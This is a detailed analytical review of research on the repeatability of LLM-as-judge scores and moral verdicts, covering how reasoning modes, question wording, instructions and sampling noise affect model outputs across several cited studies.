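The judges achieved this by giving every answer much the same mark. The average marks of the six model-written answers had a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 in the other groups. Lin points out that a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable, so stable marks do not show that a judge has read the answers.

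Marks in the group without criteria were the least dependable for ranking answers, even though they looked the steadiest. Their run-to-run variation was about 44% as large as the spread between answers. A rough calculation from Lin's pooled figures puts that ratio at about a quarter in the other groups.

The lack of spread also lowered the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between judges, which was 0.466 in the group without criteria and at least 0.94 in the others. Yet the average gap between the highest and lowest mark for the same answer was 0.080 in the group without criteria, slightly less than the 0.085 and 0.092 on questions with detailed criteria.

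The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin's data do not show which is true, because no human marked the answers. Either way, a low standard deviation between runs does not by itself show that reasoning has improved a judge. The judge must also still give different marks to answers of different quality, as Lin's judges did when they had an official answer.

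### Repeated verdicts from other judges

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. In another, MT-Bench, they decided which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, or declared a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha over the three runs.

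| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

The DeepSeek judge is a Qwen model trained on the output of the full-sized R1. It and Qwen 3 were both steadier than Llama, the only one of the three that is not a reasoning model. But the models also differ in age, developer and training, so reasoning may not explain the result. Size is an unlikely explanation, at least for Qwen 3, which has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama. Qwen 3 can also run with its reasoning switched off, and comparing its two modes would have been a much cleaner test.

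The prompts also differed between the two tasks, which complicates the comparison. On SummaC, the judges were instructed to give a single number. On MT-Bench, every judge was instructed to compare the conversations and explain itself before giving a verdict, so Llama wrote some reasoning too. Llama's gap to Qwen 3 was smaller on MT-Bench (0.30) than on SummaC (0.46), as one would expect if reasoning helped Llama, although the tasks differ in other ways.

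Two other results from the study fit the view less well. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that chain-of-thought prompting did not improve reliability on SummaC. They also had the judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The two reasoning models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency, where Llama was the most consistent.

On MT-Bench, even the steadiest judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If every case were equally uncertain and had two possible verdicts, that would mean giving the usual verdict about 85% of the time.

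Three runs are too few to show how uncertain any one verdict is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The tasks covered ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics, and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Neither model is a reasoning model, so the results roughly indicate how much judges vary without trained reasoning.

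On average, 13.6% of the trials differed from the judge's most common verdict on the task. Yagubyan calls this share a flip rate and takes it to mean that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. Two runs disagree more often than that, because either one can differ from the most common verdict.

Most of the variation came from a few tasks. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks had a minority share above 20%, while the median shares were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. The least stable result was on a reasoning task, where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict won just 44% of the trials. A share below half was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

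Yagubyan then calculated how many trials a majority vote needs. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and three trials matched it about 90% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 trials on average, but the number depends heavily on the task. An 11-trial vote will produce a judge's more frequent answer 99% of the time if the judge picks that answer in 80% of trials, but only 75% of the time if the judge picks it in 60%. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

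Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first across the 50 trials, so position bias could account for some of the changed verdicts. The 13.6% figure is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often these judges depart from their usual verdict on an identical prompt.

The judges also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or 6% of the maximum, close to the 5% in Lin's study. But the intraclass correlation between repeats was only 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly all the answers were excellent, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 points, which helps explain the low coefficients.

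Newer judges have produced very consistent totals on whole exam papers. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten university papers twice, a week apart, using a written marking scheme. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.96. Each total combines about 20 items, so errors on single items partly cancel. AlGhamdi did not vary reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much of this consistency comes from reasoning and how much from the marking scheme and the model.

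Sampling settings can also greatly affect repeatability. AlGhamdi cites a study in which Xue, Xiao, Liu and Wilson graded each response five times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like alpha, was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. If a provider requires a higher temperature for thinking mode, reasoning could therefore look less repeatable than it is.

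### Tests that change the prompt

Some of the evidence often cited for this view measures robustness rather than repeatability. Researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and check whether the verdict stays the same. A judge that passes this test may still give different verdicts when run twice on an identical prompt.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the same Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off, so other differences between models could not affect the result. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version for six biases by, for example, swapping the two answers, adding a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, or making the worse answer longer. The verdict stayed the same in about 91% of cases with thinking on and 85% with it off. Thinking raised the average for every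 bias, by the least (2 points) when they attached a name such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" to an answer and by the most (nearly 10 points) when they lengthened the worse answer.

These percentages mix bias with ordinary run-to-run variation. Suppose a judge prefers a particular answer with probability p under the original prompt and q under the altered one. If it has to choose one of the two answers, the chance that its verdicts match is

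$$P(\text{match}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

An unbiased judge has p = q, but its verdicts will still differ sometimes unless p is 0 or 1. If it gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, it will score 85% on the test. At 95%, it will score about 91%. The entire improvement could therefore come from better repeatability alone, or equally from less bias alone. Jayarao and colleagues did not measure the noise floor by running the unaltered prompts twice, so their results cannot show which happened.

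The gains were also concentrated in questions with checkable answers. Consistency when the researchers swapped the order of the answers rose from 76% to 96% on the reasoning questions, which are mainly mathematics and code, and from 73% to 80% on harder chat questions. On ordinary chat questions, it was 95% in both modes. Nearly two thirds of the average improvement in this test came from the reasoning questions. A judge has a reason to choose the same answer in either order if it can work out which one is correct, which it can't do on questions of taste.

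*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested judges by swapping answers. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and its instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The answers to each question come from six models of different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version, so the hard version's answers are closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest instability, at 0.072 on the easy version and 0.250 on the hard one.

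Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the score combines position bias with random variation. The score was very repeatable across their ten complete reruns of a small Qwen 3 model, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015. But each score averages 9,750 pairs, so individual verdicts could change between runs without affecting it much.

Within those limits, SAGE gives the view some support. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, although Feng and colleagues call the improvement minor. DeepSeek R1 was also more consistent than DeepSeek V3, scoring 0.396 against 0.467 on the hard version, where lower scores mean greater consistency. Tosato and colleagues found the reverse for R1 and V3 on personality questionnaires, though they may have used different releases. If the releases were similar, the difference in task is a more likely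 explanation than anything specific to DeepSeek.

Feng and colleagues also tested prompted reasoning by removing the standard SAGE prompt's request for a detailed explanation before the verdict. Most judges became less consistent. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's results became 52% worse, while DeepSeek V3's held steady or improved. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on writing an explanation. But with explanations, Qwen3-30B was the more consistent of those two on the hard version (0.413 compared with 0.467, where lower is more consistent), so it is questionable to call it the weaker judge, at least on this benchmark.

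Keeping the grading criteria constant improved stability more than extra reasoning did. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which cut the instability score by 16.1%. Unlike Lin's judges, this one had no official answer to work from.

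## The view that reasoning rarely changes a moral verdict and wording changes it more

Using a fixed rubric stabilized model judges' verdicts more than extra reasoning did, and research on moral questions suggests something similar. In the most direct test, switching on a model's reasoning changed fewer than one in ten verdicts. In another study, retelling a dispute from a different point of view changed about one in four. The studies used different models and questions, and part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions and counted the changes.

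### One hundred scenarios in two modes

Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, changing only the provider's reasoning setting for each model. Madur wrote the 100 scenarios, which include 15 trolley problems, 25 tests of values such as loyalty and fairness, and ten current controversies such as autonomous weapons. The rest are paraphrased pairs and scenarios that vary a person's background. Each reply had to contain a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence rating, the name of an ethical framework and a short justification. Three runs at each setting made 3,000 calls, of which 2,963 produced a usable reply.

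Verdicts varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Madur measured the effect of thinking by comparing the majority verdicts in direct mode and thinking mode.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Majority verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
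| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes would have happened without any change of mode, because two majorities of three runs can differ by chance. If a model is evenly split on a scenario, its three runs disagree 75% of the time and two separate majorities differ 50% of the time. Chance changes a smaller share of majorities when the splits are less even, so if runs disagree on seven scenarios, it would change at most about five majority verdicts, and about three if the splits are 80–20. The 8% and 9% for DeepSeek and Qwen are probably not due to chance alone. GPT-5.5's 6% is less clear, and a change of 1% could easily be chance.

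Madur gives the run-to-run figures only as a range over all ten combinations of model and mode. The study therefore shows how often thinking changed a model's usual verdict, but not whether it made verdicts more or less repeatable. The released responses could be used to compare the modes, but only roughly, because there are just three runs per scenario.

### Changes on disputed scenarios

The effect is much larger on contested questions than the low averages suggest. All five models gave the same majority verdict in direct mode on 79 of the scenarios. On the other 21, which include the footbridge dilemma, flag desecration and inheritance tax, at least one model disagreed with the rest.

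The percentages in the table amount to 25 changed verdicts. Only four were on the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed, and the other 21 were on the disputed scenarios. Thinking therefore changed about 1% of verdicts on the agreed scenarios and 20% on the disputed ones. A benchmark with more disputed scenarios would have produced a higher average rate of change from the same models.

The models agreed somewhat more on the disputed scenarios with thinking. Of the ten pairs formed by the five models, the average number in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and did not change on seven. The test on these counts gave p = 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the usual correction for that many would require a value below about 0.0025. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase,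 from −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero. Madur therefore treats the result as suggestive.

Thinking also split the models on four scenarios where they had been unanimous. A different model dissented each time, and thinking changed no other Gemini verdict in the study. Some movement in both directions is expected because of how Madur sorted the scenarios. Scenarios where one model had dissented by chance would tend to show more agreement on a retest, while unanimous scenarios could only lose agreement. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of model pairs in agreement rose only from about 90.3% to 91.5%. These figures measure agreement between models, not between runs.

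Madur found a clearer benefit from thinking in scenarios written in three versions, each about a different kind of person. Out of ten sets, thinking reduced the number with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini had one inconsistent set in either mode. But not every inconsistency is a mistake. In direct mode, DeepSeek excused theft by an unemployed parent whose children had gone two days without food and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not by a professional who simply didn't pay. These cases differ in need as well as social class, so a careful person might judge them differently.

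### Steady verdicts with changing rationales

The moral framework a model named was less stable than its verdict. Models chose from six options, including utilitarian (judging by consequences) and deontological (judging by duties and rights). Across runs of identical prompts, the named framework varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Someone who asks the same moral question twice may get the same advice justified by a different principle.

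Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. This pattern held in every model, and switching on thinking changed the majority label in 9% to 19% of scenarios. However, a label that already varies between identical runs can also change between modes by chance. If the label varied on 22 scenarios, noise could change the majority label on roughly 15 of them, by the same calculation as for verdicts. Much of the relabelling may therefore be due to chance. No single model showed a statistically significant move towards one framework.

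It is also unclear how well the label describes the reasoning. Madur counted words in the chains that are associated with each framework, such as "greatest good" and "categorical imperative". Among chains that contained any of these words, the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label in at least 90% of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen chains, 58% of GPT-5.5 chains and 24% of Claude chains. Only 25 of Claude's 286 chains contained any of the words, however. Claude's chains often express moral ideas in plain language, and providers expose different amounts of the reasoning, so Claude's low match does not show that its labels were wrong.

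The published trolley answers suggest that models may name an ethical framework to fit their verdict. All five models approved of pulling the lever and called their reasoning utilitarian. In the footbridge case, Gemini approved of the push and named utilitarianism again, but the other four rejected it and switched to deontology. Those four may have weighed consequences against rights in each case and named the framework that matched whichever they gave more weight, or they may have chosen a framework to suit a verdict they had already reached. The second explanation is more plausible in direct mode, where the prompt asked for the verdict before the framework and the justification.

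### What the comparison leaves out

Madur used each provider's lightest reasoning setting in most cases, and the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of 80. Claude averaged 33 tokens, or about two sentences, so its 1% rate of change is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini used 532 tokens and also changed 1% of its verdicts, so length doesn't fully explain the low rate. But Gemini's direct mode still allowed minimal reasoning, so the comparison was between two low levels. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, but with only five models, each from a different company, this may reflect other differences between the models rather than the amount of reasoning.

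The three models that ran at temperature zero could vary less between runs than they would at ordinary settings. The range of 0 to 7 therefore probably understates the variation people see in normal use, though by how much is unknown.

The scenarios may also have made the verdicts look steady. Many are textbook cases that probably appear in the training data with their standard answers. A model can repeat a familiar answer whether or not it reasons, and Madur could not tell recall from judgment on the scenarios where every model agreed.

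Madur tested the effect of wording with ten pairs of paraphrased questions. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without thinking. Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten pairs without thinking and on nine with it. In this study, rewording a question changed about as few verdicts as switching on thinking did. The claim that wording matters more depends on larger changes than paraphrasing.

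### Retelling a dispute

In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dispute in several ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict. Four other models, all non-reasoning, then judged the rewritten disputes. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the disputes fixed and changed the instructions.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
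|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the judgment | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

The system message is text that a developer supplies before the user's message. For comparison, the four models' verdicts differed across three identical runs in 4% to 13% of disputes.

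Changing even one sentence could change a verdict, sometimes in an unexpected direction. One man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious, and ended his post by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him. The statement added no facts about what he had done, although a reader could take it as evidence of his attitude.

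Changing the point of view had a larger effect. Turning the post into a general first-person dilemma changed 21.3% of verdicts, and describing it in the third person changed 27.3%. But the instructions for the rewritten disputes also replaced the forum's labels with ones such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault", although the third-person instructions still asked whether the main person was "the asshole". Some of these changes may therefore come from the new labels, since a person can be partly at fault without being "the asshole". Testing the new point of view with the old labels would separate the two effects.

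The confidence of the explanations changed much less than the verdicts did. Third-person retelling raised it by 0.082 markers per 100 words, or one more "clearly" or one fewer "perhaps" in about 1,200 words. Few readers would notice this shift, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it as substantial.

### Changing the instructions

The figures for changing the instructions and changing the point of view are similar, but they come from different samples. For the instruction experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose disputes so that each of four verdicts made up a quarter of the sample. In the full collection, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed only the other party. These were also the most stable verdicts. Only 8.9% of them changed when the researchers altered the text, compared with 54.0% of verdicts that blamed nobody. Because the balanced sample has a larger share of unstable verdicts,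 new instructions would probably change fewer than 23% of verdicts on an ordinary mix of disputes. The noise floor would also be higher on the balanced sample than the one measured on all disputes.

The five possible verdicts also left more room for change than Madur's yes or no. About half the changes caused by new instructions did not affect whether the writer was blamed. For example, a model might move from blaming the writer alone to blaming everyone. If the verdicts had recorded only whether the writer was to blame, changing the structured instructions would have reversed roughly 12% of them, not far above the highest rate in Madur's study.

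One of these changes is also a form of prompted reasoning. In the explanation-first condition, the models had to write a paragraph of analysis before their verdict instead of after it. This changed 22.8% of verdicts overall, ranging from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen 2.5, and raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2% to 20.5%. A short explanation can therefore change verdicts when the sample contains many disputed cases. This weakens the contrast between reasoning and wording, since asking a model to explain itself first changes both.

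Removing the instructions had the largest effect. The models saw only the dispute and replied with free-form advice, which another model then sorted into the five verdicts. The share of replies that blamed the writer alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% contained no verdict. Part of the measured change may come from the sorting. Two people classifying a sample of these replies agreed on only 66.1% using all five categories, but on 88.7% when deciding only whether the reply faulted the writer. The fall is still too large for borderline classifications alone to explain. The models seem to offer support and practical suggestions rather than blame when they aren't asked for a verdict.

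Disputes that received different verdicts on identical prompts were often also sensitive to wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the normalised entropy of verdicts over 14 runs and compared later changes with the verdict from a separate run. The correlation between entropy and the rate of change ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Their statistical models predicted a change in 15% to 25% of cases at an entropy of 0.05, and in 35% to 55% at 0.4. Repeating a prompt can therefore help identify questions that are sensitive to wording, but it cannot show which wording is better.

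### Reasoning models under changed instructions

Reasoning did little to stop verdicts from changing when the instructions changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the balanced sample to four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' overall flip rate was 19.4%, with individual rates from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The non-reasoning models had flip rates of about 22% to 28% between pairs of structured instructions.

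In the closest comparisons, agreement was only slightly higher with reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured instructions in 69.2% of cases with thinking and 67.8% without. DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, and DeepSeek V3, the model it builds on, in 58.6%. With about 1,100 cases per model, sampling error could explain these differences of 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points. Agreement was much higher for o3-mini than for GPT-4.1 (78.4% versus 58.9%), but these two models differ in more than reasoning.

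None of these comparisons measures how often the reasoning models' verdicts change between identical runs, so some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance. Thinking might have made a model less sensitive to instructions but more variable between identical runs, so that the two effects cancelled out. Testing this would require the same number of repeated runs under a single instruction.

Changing the reasoning effort setting also had a limited effect in a small pilot, where o3-mini gave the same verdict at low, medium and high effort on 17 of 20 disputes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to mean that the setting did not meaningfully control reasoning depth. The pilot is too small to give a reliable rate of change.

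### Reconsideration and unstable verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 traces from the three reasoning models that exposed their chains of thought. They used another model to mark whether each trace included any reconsideration of its conclusion, such as a check on whether it was too harsh or the best case for the person about to be blamed. A model's verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases where it reconsidered under all three instructions, compared with 76.2% of cases where it never reconsidered.

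A difficult dispute can cause a model both to reconsider and to give inconsistent verdicts, so lower agreement when it reconsiders doesn't show that reconsidering changed its mind. Suppose verdicts agree 85% of the time on 100 clear disputes and 30% of the time on 100 contested ones. The model always reconsiders on 10 of the clear disputes and 80 of the contested ones, and never reconsiders on 70 clear and 10 contested. Agreement would then be 36% with reconsideration and 78% without it, close to the published figures, even though reconsidering had no effect on any verdict.

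Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour an explanation of this kind, in which the dispute itself prompts models to reconsider. They report that when one model reconsidered a dispute, other models reconsidered the same dispute 85.2% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models reconsider overall. The main text gives a rate of 45.8% of traces, which would make 85.2% a strong sign that reconsideration clusters on particular disputes. The appendix gives 85.6%, and at that rate models would coincide about as often if each reconsidered at random. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

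Half of Claude's reasoning chains contained a check that could plausibly have changed the verdict, compared with 14% of QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B often wrote "but wait" without examining a real alternative. Claude's verdicts were also more stable when the instructions changed. If serious reconsideration generally made verdicts unstable, Claude's would more likely have been the less stable ones, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence. A proper test would add or remove reconsideration while keeping the dispute and the model the same.

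All four reasoning models date from early 2025, and the reasoning traces available for three of them averaged 353 to 638 words. The results may not hold for newer models, which may reason for much longer or hardly at all.

### Sampling noise compared with wording

In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) separated the effect of wording from sampling noise. Huang extended the work in a revised study of 1.35 million calls to ten models in 23 configurations, including GPT-5.5 with no reasoning, low effort and high effort. All the GPT-5.5 runs took place between 30 July and 21 August 2026.

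Huang measured a model's stance by having it rate both the sacrificial action in a dilemma and the alternative, rather than answer yes or no. The difference between the ratings, as a share of the scale, gives a stance from −1 (fully against the sacrifice) to 1 (fully for it). He repeated this with two rating scales, each in two directions, and three forms of question: whether the action was acceptable, whether it was right and whether the person should do it.

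In the median configuration, the form of the question accounted for 90.2% of the variance in stance across these forms, and repeated sampling accounted for the other 9.8%. Sampling accounted for at most 27.9% in any configuration, so form mattered more in GPT-5.5 at every effort level. All the models ran at a temperature of 1, yet they gave the same rating every time to 40% of the repeated questions. Repeating a question in the same form would therefore have missed most of the variation that Huang found.

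The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" was the largest single source of that variation, accounting for 44.6% of the variance between forms. A person can think an action acceptable without thinking that someone should do it, so it may be reasonable for a model to rate the two differently. The direction of the scale accounted for another 19.9% on its own. This effect is harder to defend, because reversing the scale doesn't change the moral question.

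The next table gives GPT-5.5's stance on four dilemmas, with the spread across forms in brackets. The last row gives the average spread for the 12 of the 18 dilemmas on which the models as a group leaned least towards the sacrifice.

| Dilemma | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | −0.98 (0.01) | −0.93 (0.05) | −0.95 (0.05) |
| Operations | −0.68 (0.34) | −0.77 (0.09) | −0.86 (0.12) |
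| Medicine, omission version | 0.15 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.09) | 0.55 (0.11) |
| Lifeboat | −0.19 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.17) | 0.33 (0.18) |
| Average spread, 12 dilemmas | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A little reasoning made GPT-5.5 less sensitive to the form of the question, and high effort reduced that sensitivity hardly any further. The model stayed on the same side in all of the 12 dilemmas but Lifeboat, which fits the view that reasoning rarely reverses a verdict. But its stance moved by an average of 0.20 between no reasoning and high effort, slightly more than the spread across forms at any effort level. On a graded scale, reasoning influenced GPT-5.5 at least as much as wording did.

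Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 5 moved by only about 0.06 between thinking off and maximum effort on the same dilemmas, and never changed sides. GPT-5.4 mini changed sides on three of the 12 and GPT-5.6 Luna on four. Most of these reversals started from scores near zero, but on one version of the Medicine dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini moved from −0.32 to 0.67.

### The pull of "no"

Asking for a yes-or-no answer adds further wording effects. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that language models lean towards "no" on moral dilemmas in a way that people do not. Huang then asked whether the models favoured the word "no", the last option listed or the act of rejecting. The usual instruction to "answer yes or no" can't separate these possibilities, because "no" is both the last option and the rejection.

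He asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, so that "no" rejected the action in one question and supported it in the other. He also reversed the order of the two answers. If w is the pull of the word and o is the pull of the last position, the total bias b is

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = w + o, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = w - o$$

On a scale where −1 means the model always answers "no", Claude Sonnet had a total bias of −0.32 in the first version of the study with "yes" first. The word accounted for −0.14 and the position for −0.18. With "no" first, the two effects would have opposed each other and left a bias of 0.04. Claude Haiku's bias was −0.86, mostly due to the word. GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models had almost no bias, so this kind of wording effect is large in some models and negligible in others.

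Reasoning reduced the bias where it was large, to −0.21 for Sonnet and −0.39 for Haiku. Results were mixed in the revised study. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position preference shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word preference persisted. GPT-5.4 mini's total bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at high effort. Reasoning can therefore change how much wording matters even when it doesn't change the average verdict, and more reasoning does not always reduce the bias.

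Letting models answer in their own words avoided the problem. Huang told them to decide and say what they would do, and 97.5% of 23,035 replies committed to a course of action. For the typical configuration, these choices correlated with the ratings at 0.87. In the Reddit study, by contrast, removing the form changed more than half the verdicts. One likely reason is that Huang still demanded a decision, while the Reddit models received a story and could respond with sympathy or advice.

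Huang also found that asking for reasoning often failed to produce it. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven. Madur tested the same model with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and it used an average of 33. Enabling reasoning may have hardly changed Claude's verdicts only because the model did so little of it.

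The thinking setting can still affect whether a model answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of Huang's 480 requests to rate two veterinary dilemmas, both with thinking off and at low effort. With the 8,000-token budget, it refused none. It typically used little of that budget, so the change may come from how the service handles the setting rather than from any argument in the model's chain of thought. A difference between direct mode and thinking mode is therefore not always an effect of reasoning.

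### The same model weeks later

Most repeated runs take place within a few days, but a commercial model can change later under the same name. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer the veterinary dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. One measure of its sensitivity to answer order also shifted by 0.091 over seven weeks.

That drift complicates Huang's comparison of effort levels. He collected the maximum-effort answers from Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks after the others, so a change in the service could explain some of the 0.11 drop in its position bias. If the drift was steady, two weeks would account for about 0.03, and the effort setting would account for most of the drop. Running both modes on the same days, in mixed order, would remove the need to assume steady drift.

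## Why reasoning steadies some answers and unsettles others

More reasoning made exam marks more repeatable and stated opinions less so, while most moral verdicts hardly changed. These results are compatible because reasoning affects a verdict in two ways. It removes most of the randomness from the choice of the final word, but it adds randomness in everything the model writes before that word. Whether two runs agree depends on which effect is larger, and that differs from question to question.

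### From the final word to the chain

In a direct answer, the only random draw that matters is the verdict itself. With reasoning, the model first draws a chain and then a verdict that depends on the chain. Let V be 1 if the verdict is "permissible" and 0 if it is "impermissible". The law of total variance splits the variation between runs into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = E[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid \text{chain})] + \operatorname{Var}(E[V \mid \text{chain}])$$

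The first term is the variation that remains when the model redraws its verdict from the same chain of reasoning. The second is the variation that arises because different chains can favour different verdicts. Their sum, Var(V), determines run-to-run stability, because two runs agree with probability 1 − 2Var(V).

Suppose 80% of a model's reasoning chains argue for "permissible" and lead to that verdict 99% of the time, while the other 20% argue against it and lead to it 1% of the time. The variance in verdicts is then about 0.010 within chains and 0.154 between chains. Two verdicts drawn from the same chain would agree 98% of the time, but verdicts from two fresh runs would agree only 67% of the time.

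The verdict varies little once the reasoning chain is complete, because the chain usually states or implies it. After writing "so pushing him would be wrong", a model is very unlikely to answer "permissible".

Experiments on mathematics problems show how a model's answer settles as it reasons. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They cut its chains of reasoning, which averaged 144 sentences, at each sentence and had the model finish the problem 100 times from each cut. They studied each chain up to the point where more than 98% of these continuations gave the same answer. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answers most. Calculations had less influence, perhaps because the plan had already determined which ones would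 follow.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each 6, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. If the model had started its reasoning with a different method, it might never have considered 20.

The law of total variance also applies to a partly written chain. As the chain grows, the first term (the average variance in the answer given the chain so far) shrinks, and the second (the variance in the expected answer across chains) grows by the same amount, since the total stays the same. A sentence that strongly influences the answer moves a lot of variance from the first term to the second.

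How early this happens seems to depend on the problem. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, restarted reasoning chains at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" on competition mathematics problems. When a model solved a problem confidently, the restarts often settled on the correct answer early. When it failed, they often gave many different answers. A moral dilemma has no answer key to show whether such fluctuation comes from poor reasoning or from closely balanced reasons.

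A model's reply does not always match the conclusion of its reasoning chain. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B under adversarial pressure to change its answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the flip rate was 12.0% with thinking on and 30.1% with it off. In about half of the first flips with thinking on, the chain still reached the correct answer but the reply gave a different one. The researchers used Qwen3-32B to identify each chain's conclusion from at most 6,000 characters, so they may have missed some conclusions that changed late in the chain. The first term can therefore matter when someone pushes back, but the result doesn't show how large it is when the same prompt is repeated.

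### What the judgment distribution leaves out

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, came close to measuring the first term for model judges. A judge that scores a reply from 1 to 9 gives each score a probability before it writes one. Wang and colleagues recorded these probabilities with and without having the judge write a brief explanation first. The table gives the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, for RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies.

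| Judge and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one reply | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one reply | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The distribution was narrower with reasoning in all twelve comparisons, which covered two models, three ways of judging and two datasets. But Wang and colleagues generated the explanations with greedy decoding, so each judgment came from a single chain, and they note that they did not combine judgments from many chains. The spread with reasoning therefore includes only the variation left after that one chain, while the spread without reasoning includes all the variation in the score.

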